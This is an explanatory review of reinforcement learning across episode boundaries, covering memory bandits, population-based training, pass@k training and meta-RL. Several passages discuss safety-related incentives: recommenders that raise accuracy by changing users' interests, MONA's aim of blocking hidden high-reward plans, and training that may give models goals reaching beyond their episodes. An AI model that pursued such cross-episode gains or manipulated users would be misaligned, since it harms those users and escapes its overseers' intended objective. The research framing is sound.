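General reinforcement learning methods can treat the last m presses as the state. This gives K^m states, and Malik and colleagues note that the regret of these methods typically grows at least as fast as that number. A learner does much better if it knows something about the form of the rule. The table shows how many things it then has to test, with figures for ten buttons and a rule covering up to five presses. If rewards are noisy, the learner has to repeat each test.

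| What the learner knows about the rule | What it has to test | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The reward depends on the exact order of the last m presses | K^m sequences | 100,000 |
| It depends on the current press and the one before | K² pairs | 100 |
| It depends on how often the current button appears in the last m presses | mK counts | 50 |
| It is one property of the current button times another property of the previous one | K(K + 1)/2 cycles | 55 |
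| Repeating one particular button is best | K buttons | 10 |

The third row describes a *tallying bandit*, which Malik and colleagues introduced. It suits a recommender system whose users tire of a type of content as they see more of it. Without noise, the learner can press each button m times in a row, note the reward at each count and then plan the best sequence. The learner's complete policy regret is then at most (m + 1)K, or 60 in the example.

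With noisy rewards, the regret is at most of order mK√T. The learner considers repeating cycles of √T presses, one of which always comes close to the best plan. Over 10,000 episodes with ten buttons, there are 10^100 such cycles, far too many to test separately. But every cycle is built from the same mK counts, so what the learner finds out about one count improves its estimates for every cycle that includes it. It keeps discarding cycles that look clearly worse than the best one. This method needs few episodes but an impractical amount of computation. No learner can guarantee regret below order √(mKT), so the two bounds differ by a factor of √(mK), or about 7 in the example.

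The next-button task with two buttons is a tallying bandit, because a button gives a reward if the agent has pressed it only once in the last two episodes. With three buttons it isn't, because pressing button 2 after button 1 and pressing button 2 after button 3 give the same count but different rewards.

Small changes to the rule can make the number of episodes needed grow exponentially again. *Weighted Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Igoe and colleagues, 2023) lets recent presses count for more than older ones, as they might in human memory. If the weights are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, every pattern of past presses has a different total, so the reward can again depend on the exact sequence. Even with two buttons, the learner may need about 2^m episodes.

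The problem becomes easy again if repeating one action is best in the long run, as it is with the code 1-1-1. Malik and colleagues take this condition from research on darts players, whose first throw after a break is less accurate than the ones that follow. To find the best player, an organiser can have each one throw many times in a row, ignore the early throws and gradually drop the weaker players. This method has regret of order √(KT) + (m + M)K, up to logarithmic factors, where M is an upper limit on m that the learner must know in advance. Without such a limit, no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T.

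Other rules depend on how long the learner has used an arm or left it alone. *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two arms. The first gives a reward of 1 after a rest but a small reward ε if the learner has just used it, and the second always gives 0. If ε is 0.01, a learner that always takes the higher immediate reward stays with the first arm and earns about 11 over 1,000 episodes, while a learner that alternates earns 500. The learner therefore needs credit assignment as well as memory, because it has to give up 0.01 now to earn 1 in the next episode.

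Finding the best plan for such arms is NP-hard even if the learner knows every reward in advance. But Laforgue and colleagues prove that repeating a well-chosen cycle of d presses comes within (K + 2)/d of the best average reward. With ten arms (K = 10) and a cycle of 1,000 presses, the gap is at most 0.012 per episode. The proof requires that an arm's reward never rises while the learner keeps repeating it, but the reward may rise and fall in any way while the arm rests, which allows for seasonal patterns. A longer cycle gets closer to the best plan but takes longer to learn. With the cycle length that best balances the two, regret is of order KT^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors.

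*Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits* (Khosravi, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2025) models users whose interest depends on what a platform showed them before. Clickbait, for example, may attract a click now but make the user less likely to click later. Each arm has an immediate appeal r and an after-effect b, both between 0 and 1. The user's interest q moves towards the b of each arm the platform shows, and the reward is r times q. When interest changes fastest, q equals the b of the previous arm. The paper proves that the best plan in this case is to alternate between two arms or repeat one.

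In their example, arm A has r = 1 and b = 0, and arm B has r = 0 and b = 1. Alternating between them earns 1 every second episode, an average of 0.5. Arm C has the same value for r and b. If that value is 0.78, repeating C earns more, about 0.61 per episode. But after showing C, a learner that maximizes immediate reward will switch to A, which earns 0.78 but leaves the next episode with no reward, whichever arm it shows.

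With three arms, there are only six candidates for the best plan, including those that repeat a single arm. The learner tests each for many rounds in a row, because every switch loses some reward and mixes up the after-effects. Its regret is of order K√T, and Khosravi and colleagues prove that this is the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. If interest changes at a moderate pace, regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3). If it changes so slowly that a noticeable shift takes about as long as the whole experiment, the researchers can guarantee only about 63% of the best plan's reward. Standard bandit algorithms sometimes settle on one arm when the best plan uses two, and their regret then grows in proportion to T.

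In these models, a longer memory often slows learning for the whole run. *Bellman-Centric Learning* (Liu and Jia, 2026) shows that it needn't if the learner already knows how past actions affect rewards. In the paper's model, recent actions transform a list of d unknown numbers in a known way, and the learner has to estimate only those numbers. Earlier bounds on lost reward in similar problems, including one in *Generalized Linear Bandits with Memory* (2026), contained a term that grew with √(MT), where M is the length of the memory and T is the number of rounds. Liu and Jia replace this with a one-time loss of order dM, plus the usual loss of order d√T from estimating the numbers, up to logarithmic factors and constants for the size of the rewards and the noise.

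The algorithm plans ahead for the consequences of each action and makes a new plan only when it has learned substantially more. Each new plan may start from an unfavourable history, but the algorithm makes only about d log T plans. The one-off loss is unavoidable because, in the hardest case, the learner has to repeat an action M times before it can tell whether it is the right one, and it may have to do this for all d candidates.

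Liu and Jia tested a similar case with ten actions, where an action could give a reward only if the learner had also chosen it in each of the last M rounds. At the largest M they tried, 1,000, testing all ten actions takes about 10,000 rounds, although there are 10^1,000 possible histories of that length. Over a million rounds, their algorithm's regret was at least 61% lower than the alternatives'. But their algorithm had a built-in rule that only repeated actions could give a reward, while the agent in the code task has to discover how past presses affect the reward.

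## Does training on single episodes ever pick up rewards from later ones?

Some training methods that look episodic teach agents to give up reward in one episode for more in the next, which an episodic learner should never learn to do. The investment task is a good test of this because it requires credit assignment across episodes but no memory of earlier ones.

The table gives the rewards that Krueger and colleagues chose for it.

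| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | +½ | 0 |

### Two slopes

Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p in every episode. Cooperation then brings in p per episode on average and costs p/2, so the long-run average reward is

−½ + p − p/2 = p/2 − ½.

This has a slope of +½, so the agent earns more reward the more often it cooperates. Within a single episode, however, the previous action is already fixed, so raising p only makes the agent more likely to receive the lower immediate reward from cooperating, and the slope is −½.

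*REINFORCE*, one of the simplest reinforcement learning methods, follows the slope within the episode if it counts only immediate rewards. In the experiments, one adjustable number determined how likely the agent was to cooperate. After each episode, REINFORCE changes this number in proportion to the size of the reward, making the agent's latest action more likely if the reward was positive and less likely if it was negative. The table below shows how far each outcome moves the number towards cooperation when the agent cooperates half the time and the step size is 1.

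| | Defects now | Cooperates now | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | +¼ | −½ | −⅛ |
| Cooperated last time | −¼ | 0 | −⅛ |

On average, training moves the agent towards defection by the same amount whether it cooperated or defected in the previous episode. Earlier cooperation adds 1 to the current reward, but this reinforces whichever action the agent takes now. At p = 0.5, that action is equally likely to be cooperation or defection, so the effects cancel. They also cancel at other values of p, because REINFORCE makes a larger change after a rarer action.

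In Carlsmith's version of the game, an agent can each day either take a reward of 1 or give 10 to the next day's agent. Giving lowers that day's reward by 1 but raises the long-run total by 9. Carlsmith understood from people who know more about reinforcement learning that simple training of this kind leads to defection, but was unsure. A day that begins with a gift goes much better than expected, so training might reinforce the generous policy that led to it.

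By the same calculation, an agent that gives half the time expects a reward of 5.5 a day. After a gift, its reward is 4.5 above expectation if it gives, which moves it towards giving by 2.25, and 5.5 above if it doesn't, which moves it away from giving by 2.75. Without a gift, its reward is below expectation, so giving moves it away from giving by 2.75 and keeping moves it towards giving by 2.25. In both cases, the average update is ¼ away from giving. Single updates are about ten times as large as this average, so luck can make a learner more generous for a while, but the trend is towards keeping the reward.

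### Adding an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues found that agents trained with REINFORCE alone almost always learned to defect. They then added *population-based training* (PBT), which trains many learners side by side. After every T episodes, they scored each learner by its reward in the last episode, replaced the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, and randomly adjusted settings such as the learning rate.

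Many agents now learned to cooperate, even though their own training still ignored later episodes. Cooperation was more common with shorter intervals, which give PBT more chances to select, and with larger populations, which are more likely to contain a few exceptionally cooperative agents. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000.

The same pattern appeared in a prediction task. A learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so zero was the best prediction for each. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stopped varying in the next round and became easy to predict. Learners almost never exploited this under ordinary training, but they often did under population-based training (PBT) with a large population.

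One explanation is that an outer loop can select over a longer period than the inner training does. To test this, the researchers replaced PBT with a second layer of REINFORCE that maximised the total reward of the last T episodes. An agent that cooperates for ten episodes gives up 5 in reward and gains 9 before the interval ends, so an outer loop with T = 10 should favour cooperation. With T = 1, the agent loses ½ and gains nothing before the interval ends. As predicted, the agents learned to cooperate only when T was greater than 1.

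But PBT led to cooperation even when T was 1, so it must also work in some other way. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it exploits a correlation between cooperation and reward. Cooperating never raises the current reward, but an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperators tend to earn more. PBT copies agents with high rewards regardless of what caused those rewards.

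Their example has five agents that always cooperate and earn 0. If agent 1 switches to defection, it earns ½, and PBT replaces another agent, say agent 2, with a copy of it. In the next episode, agent 2 defects too and earns ½, because it cooperated last time, while agent 1 earns −½. PBT then replaces agent 1 with a copy of agent 2, which changes nothing because both defect. If we continue with the same rules, both defectors earn −½ in the following episode while the other three earn 0. PBT therefore turns the defectors back into cooperators one at a time, and defection never spreads to more than two of the five agents.

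### Q-learning can get stuck in cooperation

Q-learning can exploit the same correlation without any outer loop. In this experiment, the agent kept an average of the immediate rewards it had received for each action. It took the action with the higher average 90% of the time and otherwise chose at random. If each action were equally likely to follow cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½, so the agent would defect. But the agent usually repeats its previous action, so the averages give more weight to cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting after defecting, which earns −½.

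In three of the first five runs, the agent cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. Its average rewards for cooperating and defecting both hovered around −0.07 in those runs, probably because of a feedback loop. When a cooperating agent defects at random, it earns ½, which raises the average for defecting. Once that average is higher, the agent keeps defecting and earns −½ each time after the first, until the average drops and it goes back to cooperating. In the runs that ended in defection, the averages were about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

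The result is fragile, though. Only 10 of 30 runs led to cooperation, and all of them had a favourable start, in which the researchers gave the agent an invented memory of defecting for a reward of −½ and began the game as if the agent had just cooperated. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. Cooperation did persist when they extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, but they haven't proved that it would last indefinitely.

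### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tested *context swapping*, a way to remove the incentive. Each learner moves to a different copy of the environment after every step. If it cooperates, the benefit goes to the next learner to arrive, so cooperators no longer score better than defectors. If there are more copies than steps in an interval, no learner returns to the same copy before PBT's next selection.

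In the investment and prediction tasks, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of training without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With context swapping, no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time.

It failed in a more complicated simulation of a news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article a user would click, and its predictions determined which article appeared at the top. Seeing an article at the top always increased that user type's interest in similar articles, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. The network could become more accurate by learning what users wanted, or by changing what they wanted and which of them came back.

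The researchers ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without it. The PBT trials used 20 learners and selected for accuracy every ten steps. PBT made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made the audience and its interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. The audience typically narrowed to a single user type within a few hundred steps. Since more accurate recommenders might change their users more even without PBT, the researchers also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. In that comparison, PBT was associated with more change only above 60% accuracy, and with less change at low accuracy.

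These results appeared only when the user types were about equally common at the start and the make-up of the audience changed faster than individual interests. The simulation also builds in users whose interests respond to recommendations, so it shows that an outer loop can amplify such an effect but gives little evidence of how strong the effect is on real news sites.

Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce these changes, and without PBT it mainly hampered learning, probably because the copies of the environment diverged and a recommender that suited one audience didn't suit the next. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) groups context swapping with other methods that change the training environment to remove an incentive to control part of it. It points out that Krueger and colleagues don't explicitly separate the parts an agent shouldn't try to influence from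 the rest.

Some designers want training to ignore later consequences. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combines short-sighted training with far-sighted approval to keep agents from learning multi-step plans that earn high reward in undesirable ways humans can't detect. An outer loop that selected agents for their later rewards could undermine this.

### How can we tell whether training is episodic?

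This question came up in September 2019 in the comments on Wei Dai's post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019). A commenter named Ofer described a training method that leaves a model unchanged if it achieves the current episode's goal and otherwise replaces all its weights with random ones. Each decision depends only on the current episode, but over a long run the method should end up with a model that achieves the goal in every later episode, if such a model exists.

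For example, suppose the goal in the investment task is to earn at least 0, and each random model either always cooperates or always defects. A defector that follows a cooperator earns ½ and survives its first episode, but it then earns −½ and the method replaces it. A cooperator that follows another cooperator earns 0 in every episode, so the method keeps it and training ends in cooperation.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that this method isn't episodic, because it optimises total performance and effectively ignores the boundaries between episodes. Wei Dai objected that this wasn't obvious from the method's description, and that he had needed to simulate it mentally to see this. Christiano knew of no mechanical test, but suggested asking whether training is more likely to produce a policy if that policy leads to high rewards in future episodes. For Ofer's method the answer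 is clearly yes, since no other policy lasts. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no obvious mechanism for favouring such policies, and Christiano said that most methods in common use are known to converge, at least roughly, on the best reward per episode.

Ofer accepted that the argument doesn't apply to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, but thought it still applied to evolutionary algorithms. PBT's copying step is evolutionary, so the later experiments support that view.

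Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, raised a separate worry that training might produce an agent that helps later episodes even if it never rewards the agent for doing so, because such agents could be simpler or easier to find. Wei Dai expected gradient descent to keep making the agent more short-sighted, since caring about later episodes reduces reward in the current one. Hubinger answered that an agent that has learned to value later steps within an episode might naturally keep valuing later steps past the artificial boundary between episodes.

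Which of them is right may depend on the task. In the investment task, helping the next episode always lowers the current episode's reward by ½, so gradient descent should remove the habit. If helping didn't lower the current reward, no reward signal would discourage it.

Carlsmith allows for the possibility that training on single episodes picks up rewards from later ones by defining the "incentivized" episode by what training directly punishes. If training runs from January to July, this episode can't be longer than six months, because later consequences never affect the weights. But a model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes could still acquire the goal of collecting as many as possible over all time. One reader objected that the concept of an incentivized episode is confused, and that some outcomes it rules out by definition may only be rare.

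The definition relies on whether consequences affect the updates, and plain REINFORCE shows why that can be hard to apply. In the investment task, each update depends on what the agent did last time, but this dependence cancels on average and so creates no pressure to cooperate. To find out where credit stops, we therefore have to ask which way the updates push on average and which models survive any further selection.

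Outer loops can be easy to overlook. In an example Carlsmith credits to the researcher Mark Xu, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, and only the agent that does best in the last game survives. An agent that could sacrifice earlier games to win the last one would have an advantage. *Non-myopia stories* describes 100 artificial stamp collectors that gradient descent updates every 10 days. Every 50 days, an outer loop replaces the worst half with copies of the best half, which favours collectors that do well over the longer period. Researchers who try several training methods and keep the best one also form an outer loop, though Carlsmith expects its influence to be weak compared with gradient descent.

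### Scoring several attempts together

Some training methods deliberately reward several attempts as a group. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) points out that people often give a language model the same problem several times and look for one answer that works. *Pass@k* measures success at this as the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k if each attempt succeeds with probability p. If we treat each attempt as an episode, the reward spans k episodes, and the model is a reset agent because it can't see its other attempts.

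Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, derived how much credit to give each attempt when a model makes n attempts at a problem. Each correct attempt receives k/n. Each incorrect one receives k/n multiplied by the probability that k − 1 attempts drawn at random from the others include a correct one. With four attempts and k = 2, a single correct attempt receives ½ and the three incorrect ones receive 1/6 each. If three of the four are correct, every possible pair contains a correct attempt, so all four receive ½ and training no longer favours the correct attempts over the incorrect one.

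*Poly-EPO* (2026) uses a more general framework called set reinforcement learning, in which the reward can depend on any property of the group of attempts and every attempt gets equal credit.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that, for a single problem, pass@k training pushes the model in the same direction as ordinary training but with a different strength. Differentiating the formula for pass@k shows that the push is multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt. With k = 8, this factor is about 5.6 for a problem the model solves 5% of the time and less than 0.000001 for one it solves 90% of the time. Hard problems therefore dominate training, and if the changes that help with them interfere with easier ones, the model's success on the first attempt can fall.

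Walder and Karkhanis found such a trade-off on competition mathematics but not on a set of difficult visual puzzles. The table shows the percentage of test problems that two small language models solved after training with k = 1 and k = 8.

| Problems and model | First attempt, k = 1 | First attempt, k = 8 | Within 16 attempts, k = 1 | Within 16 attempts, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Gemma 2 9B | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
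| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Puzzles, Gemma 2 9B | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
| Puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

On the puzzles, ordinary training stalled because the models rarely found a solution to learn from. During training, Gemma solved 12% of the training puzzles at least once with k = 1, compared with 84% with k = 8. Training can also start with k = 8 and switch to k = 1 later. In one experiment, switching after 1,500 steps improved the results for several attempts without lowering success on the first.

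Rewarding a group of attempts together doesn't always make randomness worthwhile. If one answer is known to be right, the best policy is to give it every time, however many attempts there are. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about several methods that optimise a single reward function, and uses uncertainty about the reward to produce varied behaviour. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) notes that rewarding the best of several attempts is an older idea than pass@k training.

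Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, show how uncertainty and retries together can make it best to act randomly. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward, and there is a 75% chance that it is the right-hand one. With one press, an agent should always choose the right-hand button. With two independent presses, where only the better result counts, it should choose that button with probability ¾ each time, which raises its chance of success from 75% to about 81%. An agent that remembered its first press would try both buttons and always succeed. In small arcade-style games, a method based on this principle outperformed a standard one that adds a bonus for randomness.

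The gap can be much larger if the attempts have to differ. Suppose a machine with five buttons gives a reward only if five presses cover all of them. An agent that always presses the same button never earns it. An agent that chooses each press independently does best by giving every button a probability of 1/5, which covers all five with probability 5!/5⁵ = 120/3,125, or 3.84%. An agent that remembers its presses can succeed every time. The table compares this reward with two more lenient ones.

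| Reward for five presses | Same button every time | Independent random presses | Presses with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if they cover all five buttons | 0 | 0.0384 | 1 |
| 1 if they include one unknown winning button | 0.2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 for each different button | 1 | 3.36 | 5 |

Training on groups can lead a model to these random policies, but it can't raise their rewards further while the attempts remain independent and identical. Numbering the attempts would remove this limit, as a visible episode counter does in the next-button task. The model could also produce all its answers in a single attempt, which *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) trains models to do. It scores each set of answers under different weightings of several criteria, and proves that the best sets under this scoring consist of distinct answers.

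A search that remembers its earlier attempts can always do at least as well as independent searches with the same total budget. *Failing to Explore* (2026) proves this for two search tasks by noting that a single agent can make every attempt the separate agents would have made. The proof applies to the best possible single agent, but a real model may use its memory badly.

*ReAPO* (2026) had small language models make either k independent attempts or k/2 pairs of attempts, with a second attempt only if a checker rejected the first. Independent attempts were competitive with very small budgets, but with larger ones the models solved more problems when they knew that their first attempt had failed. One model began a third of its second attempts with "Let's try a different approach". *The Road Less Traveled* (2025) makes trying different approaches part of training by having a model draft a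 series of methods and then write a solution with each. It reports that this restored variety even in models whose answers had become nearly uniform.

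## Can agents be trained to use what happened in earlier episodes?

A model that makes several independent attempts can't build on any of them, even if training rewards the attempts as a group. *Meta-reinforcement learning*, or meta-RL, lets the agent keep its working memory through a lifetime of many episodes, and it credits each action with rewards from later episodes in that lifetime. Meta-RL therefore deliberately creates the incentives across episodes that an outer loop can create by accident.

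### Training on whole lifetimes

RL², the method of Duan and colleagues, has five steps.

1. Draw a task at random from a family of related tasks, such as mazes with different layouts.
2. Run an episode. At each step, a recurrent network receives the current state, its last action, the resulting reward and a signal that shows whether an episode has just ended.
3. Run more episodes of the same task without wiping the network's internal activity.
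4. After a fixed number of episodes, wipe the internal activity and draw a new task.
5. Adjust the network's weights to increase the total reward of a lifetime, with a discount for later rewards.

The name refers to two layers of reinforcement learning. A slow algorithm changes the agent's weights over many lifetimes. Within a lifetime, the weights stay fixed, and the agent's changing internal activity acts as a second, faster learning algorithm. The slow algorithm can be a standard one because it treats a lifetime as one long episode in which the agent can't directly see which task it faces.

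At about the same time, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues described the same scheme in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), though they call a whole lifetime an "episode". In their bandit experiments, training traced errors back through the entire lifetime, so the network could learn to store information many pulls before it became useful. When they removed past rewards from the network's inputs, its performance fell to chance.

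Duan and colleagues trained agents on small mazes with two episodes per lifetime. In the best run, successful routes averaged 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second, because the agent usually remembered where the target was, though it occasionally forgot and searched again. When the researchers extended the lifetime to five episodes, routes in the last three averaged 43 to 44 steps, so the agent kept most of its gain but didn't improve further.

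On bandit problems with 50 arms and 10 pulls, RL² earned an average reward of 6.8, against 6.5 for the Gittins index, a classical method for such problems. With 500 pulls, RL² earned 439 and the Gittins index 464. When the researchers trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, it matched the index's performance. The network could therefore store everything it needed, but reinforcement learning had not taught it the best way to use that memory.

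An agent trained this way can learn to give up reward for information. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the agent has five pulls on eleven arms. Nine arms give a reward of 1, one gives 5, and the eleventh gives between 0.1 and 1, with the exact amount indicating which arm gives 5. Trying the ordinary arms one by one until it finds the best would earn the agent 11 on average. The trained agent instead pulled the eleventh arm first and then the arm it indicated. This strategy gives up an average of 0.85 on the first pull but earns 5 on each of the other four, for an average total of 20.55.

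### Which patterns can it teach?

The tasks used in training determine what the agent looks for. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on pairs of arms whose chances of giving a reward added up to 1, so each arm gave information about the other. Compared with agents trained on unrelated arms, these agents did better on such pairs but worse on unrelated arms.

The same should hold for patterns that span episodes. If every machine in training has its buttons in the same order, the weights can store the order, and the agent has to remember only its last press. If the order changes from one lifetime to the next, the agent also has to learn how to work out the order. An agent that has practised only on circles of buttons may have no useful way to search for a code.

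The lifetime also has to be long enough to make cooperating in the first episode worthwhile. Two episodes are enough in the investment task, as they are with Krueger and colleagues' outer loop. If later episodes count for less, the next episode's reward must count for more than half as much as the current one's.

The code task can need much longer lifetimes. If the code is always 2-1-3, three episodes are enough to enter it once, and training can gradually store it in the weights. If every lifetime has a new code of three presses on three buttons, an agent with three episodes succeeds 1 time in 27 and then has no time to use what it found. Trying all 27 codes takes 29 presses, so the agent needs a lifetime of dozens of episodes to learn to search for a code and then repeat it. For similar reasons, an agent with a lifetime of five episodes can't discover that a button gives a reward every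 seventh episode.

Agents can also be trained to handle patterns that change at random. Wang and colleagues trained an agent on two arms whose reward probabilities changed quickly in some lifetimes and slowly in others. The agent had to infer the speed from its own rewards. It gave more weight to recent rewards when the arms were changing quickly, and it lost less reward than a simple learning rule with the best fixed step size.

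### A reward function that remembers

The memory can also be outside the agent. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) puts it in the reward function. Each lifetime begins with a new agent whose weights are random. The agent acts only on what it currently sees and learns from one episode at a time, so it is both a reset agent and an episodic learner.

However, the agent learns from a substitute reward instead of the task's own. A separate recurrent network computes this reward at every step from the full history of the lifetime. The network keeps its weights from one lifetime to the next, and training adjusts them so that agents that learn from the substitute reward collect more of the real one over their lifetimes. Tracing the substitute reward's effect through thousands of updates to the agent would take too much computation, so the method traces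 it through a limited number and uses a learned estimate of the real reward still to come.

In one environment, an agent can visit objects A, B and C. B is never worth visiting, but the values of A and C vary between lifetimes. The substitute reward led the agent to visit either A or C in the first episode, the other in the second, and then whichever was worth more. This was possible because the reward function retained information about what the agent had found in earlier episodes, which the agent itself could not do.

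In a second environment, one of A and C was worth 1 and the other −1, and they swapped values every 250 episodes in a lifetime of 1,000. B was always worth −0.5. A few episodes before a swap, the substitute reward began to penalise the agent for visiting its favourite object. The agent's choices became more random, so it adapted quickly when the values changed. Agents that learned from the real reward took longer to recover, whether they maximised it over an episode or a lifetime, and so did agents with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places.

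The comparison shows the value of experience from earlier lifetimes, because the other agents had none and couldn't have known that a swap was coming. It also shows credit being assigned across episodes, since the penalty lowers reward somewhat before the swap and raises it by more afterwards. But the swap happens on a schedule, so a persistent agent that counted episodes could change objects at the right moment. The reward function has to start the penalty early because it can influence the agent only through training.

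Zheng and colleagues also compared their method with RL². RL² scored higher at first because its policy had already learned how to move around, but both methods eventually reached similar scores. The learned reward could still train agents when the researchers reversed the directions of the agents' movements, while RL² performed poorly with this change. The learned reward could also train agents that used Q-learning, a different algorithm from the one used in training.

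Removing either long-term element made the method worse. A reward function given only the current step performed poorly, and one trained to increase the reward of single episodes did worse in three of the four environments, including the one with the swaps.

### Tasks that come back

RL² wipes its memory whenever the task changes, so it has to relearn an old task if it returns. Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Been There, Done That*, added a second memory that is not wiped. At the end of each task, the agent saves its internal activity there with a visible label for the task. When it later sees a similar label, it retrieves the saved activity and adds it to its current activity, with a learned gate controlling how much is added.

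In their bandit tasks, one of ten arms gave a reward 90% of the time and the others 10%. The agent had ten pulls per episode, and each of ten labeled tasks came up ten times in random order. The researchers then matched the labels with new arms, so the agent couldn't learn in its weights which arm was best for each label. The agent with the store got far more reward than RL²-style agents without a store, including an agent that could see the labels.

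In a harder version, the label was a handwritten character, drawn differently each time. The agent lost less reward each time it returned to a task, even though its weights were frozen during the test. An agent without the store did not improve in this way. When the researchers instead fed the saved activity to the network as an extra input, performance fell to chance.

The store helps only if something visible identifies the task. If several tasks alternate, the agent can also use the labels to work out where it is in the rotation. The next-button task has no such clue, so the agent would need an unbroken memory of its last press.

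### When exploration costs reward

An agent implicitly needs to explore early to maximise reward over several episodes, according to the review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But Norman and Clune (2023) found in *First-Explore, then Exploit* that agents may never learn this, however long they train.

Training is difficult because exploring and using the results are separate skills, and each is worth little without the other. In one of their environments, an agent moves through a dark room in which some squares give or take away reward. A square's value is between −4 and 2, so visiting a new one loses 1 on average. One in three is positive, and those are worth 1 on average. In a lifetime of ten episodes, an agent that finds a positive square in the first can return to it in the other nine. Each new square visited in the first episode is therefore worth an average of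 9 × ⅓ × 1 = 3 in later reward, which exceeds the initial loss of 1.

But an untrained agent doesn't reliably return to good squares. If it returns to them less than a third of the time, exploring loses more reward than it gains, even if the agent never revisits a bad square. Training therefore teaches the agent to stop exploring, so it no longer finds good squares that it could practise returning to.

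First-Explore trains two policies. The *exploit policy* is trained to earn as much as possible in one episode, given what earlier exploration found. The *explore policy* is trained to improve the next exploit episode, regardless of its own reward. During training, an explore episode counts as good if the next exploit episode earns more than any previous one, and an exploit episode counts as good if it at least matches the best so far. Each policy learns to imitate its own good episodes. After training, the researchers test different numbers of explore episodes and use the number that gives the highest total reward.

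The First-Explore paper compared its method with RL² and two later meta-RL methods, VariBAD and HyperX. One environment was a bandit in which one arm always gave a reward of 0.5. The other arms averaged 0, but some gave more than 0.5. Another environment was a maze in which the agent could see where the rewards were but not whether they were good or bad.

| Average total reward | Safe arm, 100 pulls | Dark room | Maze |
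|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | not compared | 0.2 | 0 |
| HyperX | not compared | −0.2 | 0.07 |
| Random actions | 5.2 | −5.5 | −0.23 |

In four of five training runs, RL² learned to pull only the safe arm and earned exactly 50. In the maze, RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on the spot, which avoids every reward location. When the researchers removed the penalty for exploring, by lowering the safe arm's reward to 0 or making every square in the dark room worth at least 0, the older methods did much better. This is good evidence that they failed because exploring meant giving up reward early on.

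First-Explore's explore policy gets credit only for the next exploit episode, so it doesn't learn to explore in ways that make later exploration more useful. In the code task, if the code were 2-1-3, it could learn to press 1 after 2, because the exploit policy can then press 3 and earn the reward. But it would get no credit for pressing 2, which only sets up another explore episode. Norman and Clune suggest giving the explore policy credit for all later exploit episodes. They also warn that a policy that ignores its own reward ignores penalties for dangerous actions, which matters outside simulations.

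### From small networks to language models

Agents can also avoid the problem by imitation, as Duan and colleagues' network did when it copied the Gittins index. Algorithm Distillation trains a transformer on records of other agents learning, so that it continues the improvement within its own context window. The Decision Pre-Trained Transformer learns to predict good actions from a record of earlier experience. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) scaled up the Decision Pre-Trained Transformer to hundreds of tasks. On tasks it hadn't trained on, their agent did better than earlier large agents based on Algorithm Distillation.

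A language model can already read its earlier attempts, but it has to learn to use them. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* introduced LaMer, a method that gives a small language model up to three attempts at the same task and stops when one succeeds. After each failure, the model writes a reflection to use in its next attempt. Training rewards the reflection according to how well the next attempt goes, so the model gets credit across the episode boundary.

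The next attempt's reward counts 0.6 times as much as the current attempt's, and the reward from the attempt after that counts 0.36 times as much. (In the investment task, a discount of 0.6 would be just enough to make cooperation worthwhile.) The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by LaMer and by the best ordinary training method, in which attempts were independent.

| | Sokoban | Minesweeper | Web shop |
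|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, ordinary training | 41.6 | 52.0 | 73.4 |
| First attempt, LaMer | 42.4 | 44.1 | 67.8 |
| Within two attempts, ordinary training | 43.6 | 54.9 | 74.6 |
| Within two attempts, LaMer | 52.0 | 66.4 | 84.4 |

On Minesweeper and the web shop, LaMer did worse than ordinary training on the first attempt but much better by the second, as we would expect if it had learned to give up some early success for information. The sacrifice was worthwhile under LaMer's own objective, discounted reward over three attempts. On Minesweeper, if a success is worth 1, that reward is about 0.60, compared with 0.54 for ordinary training.

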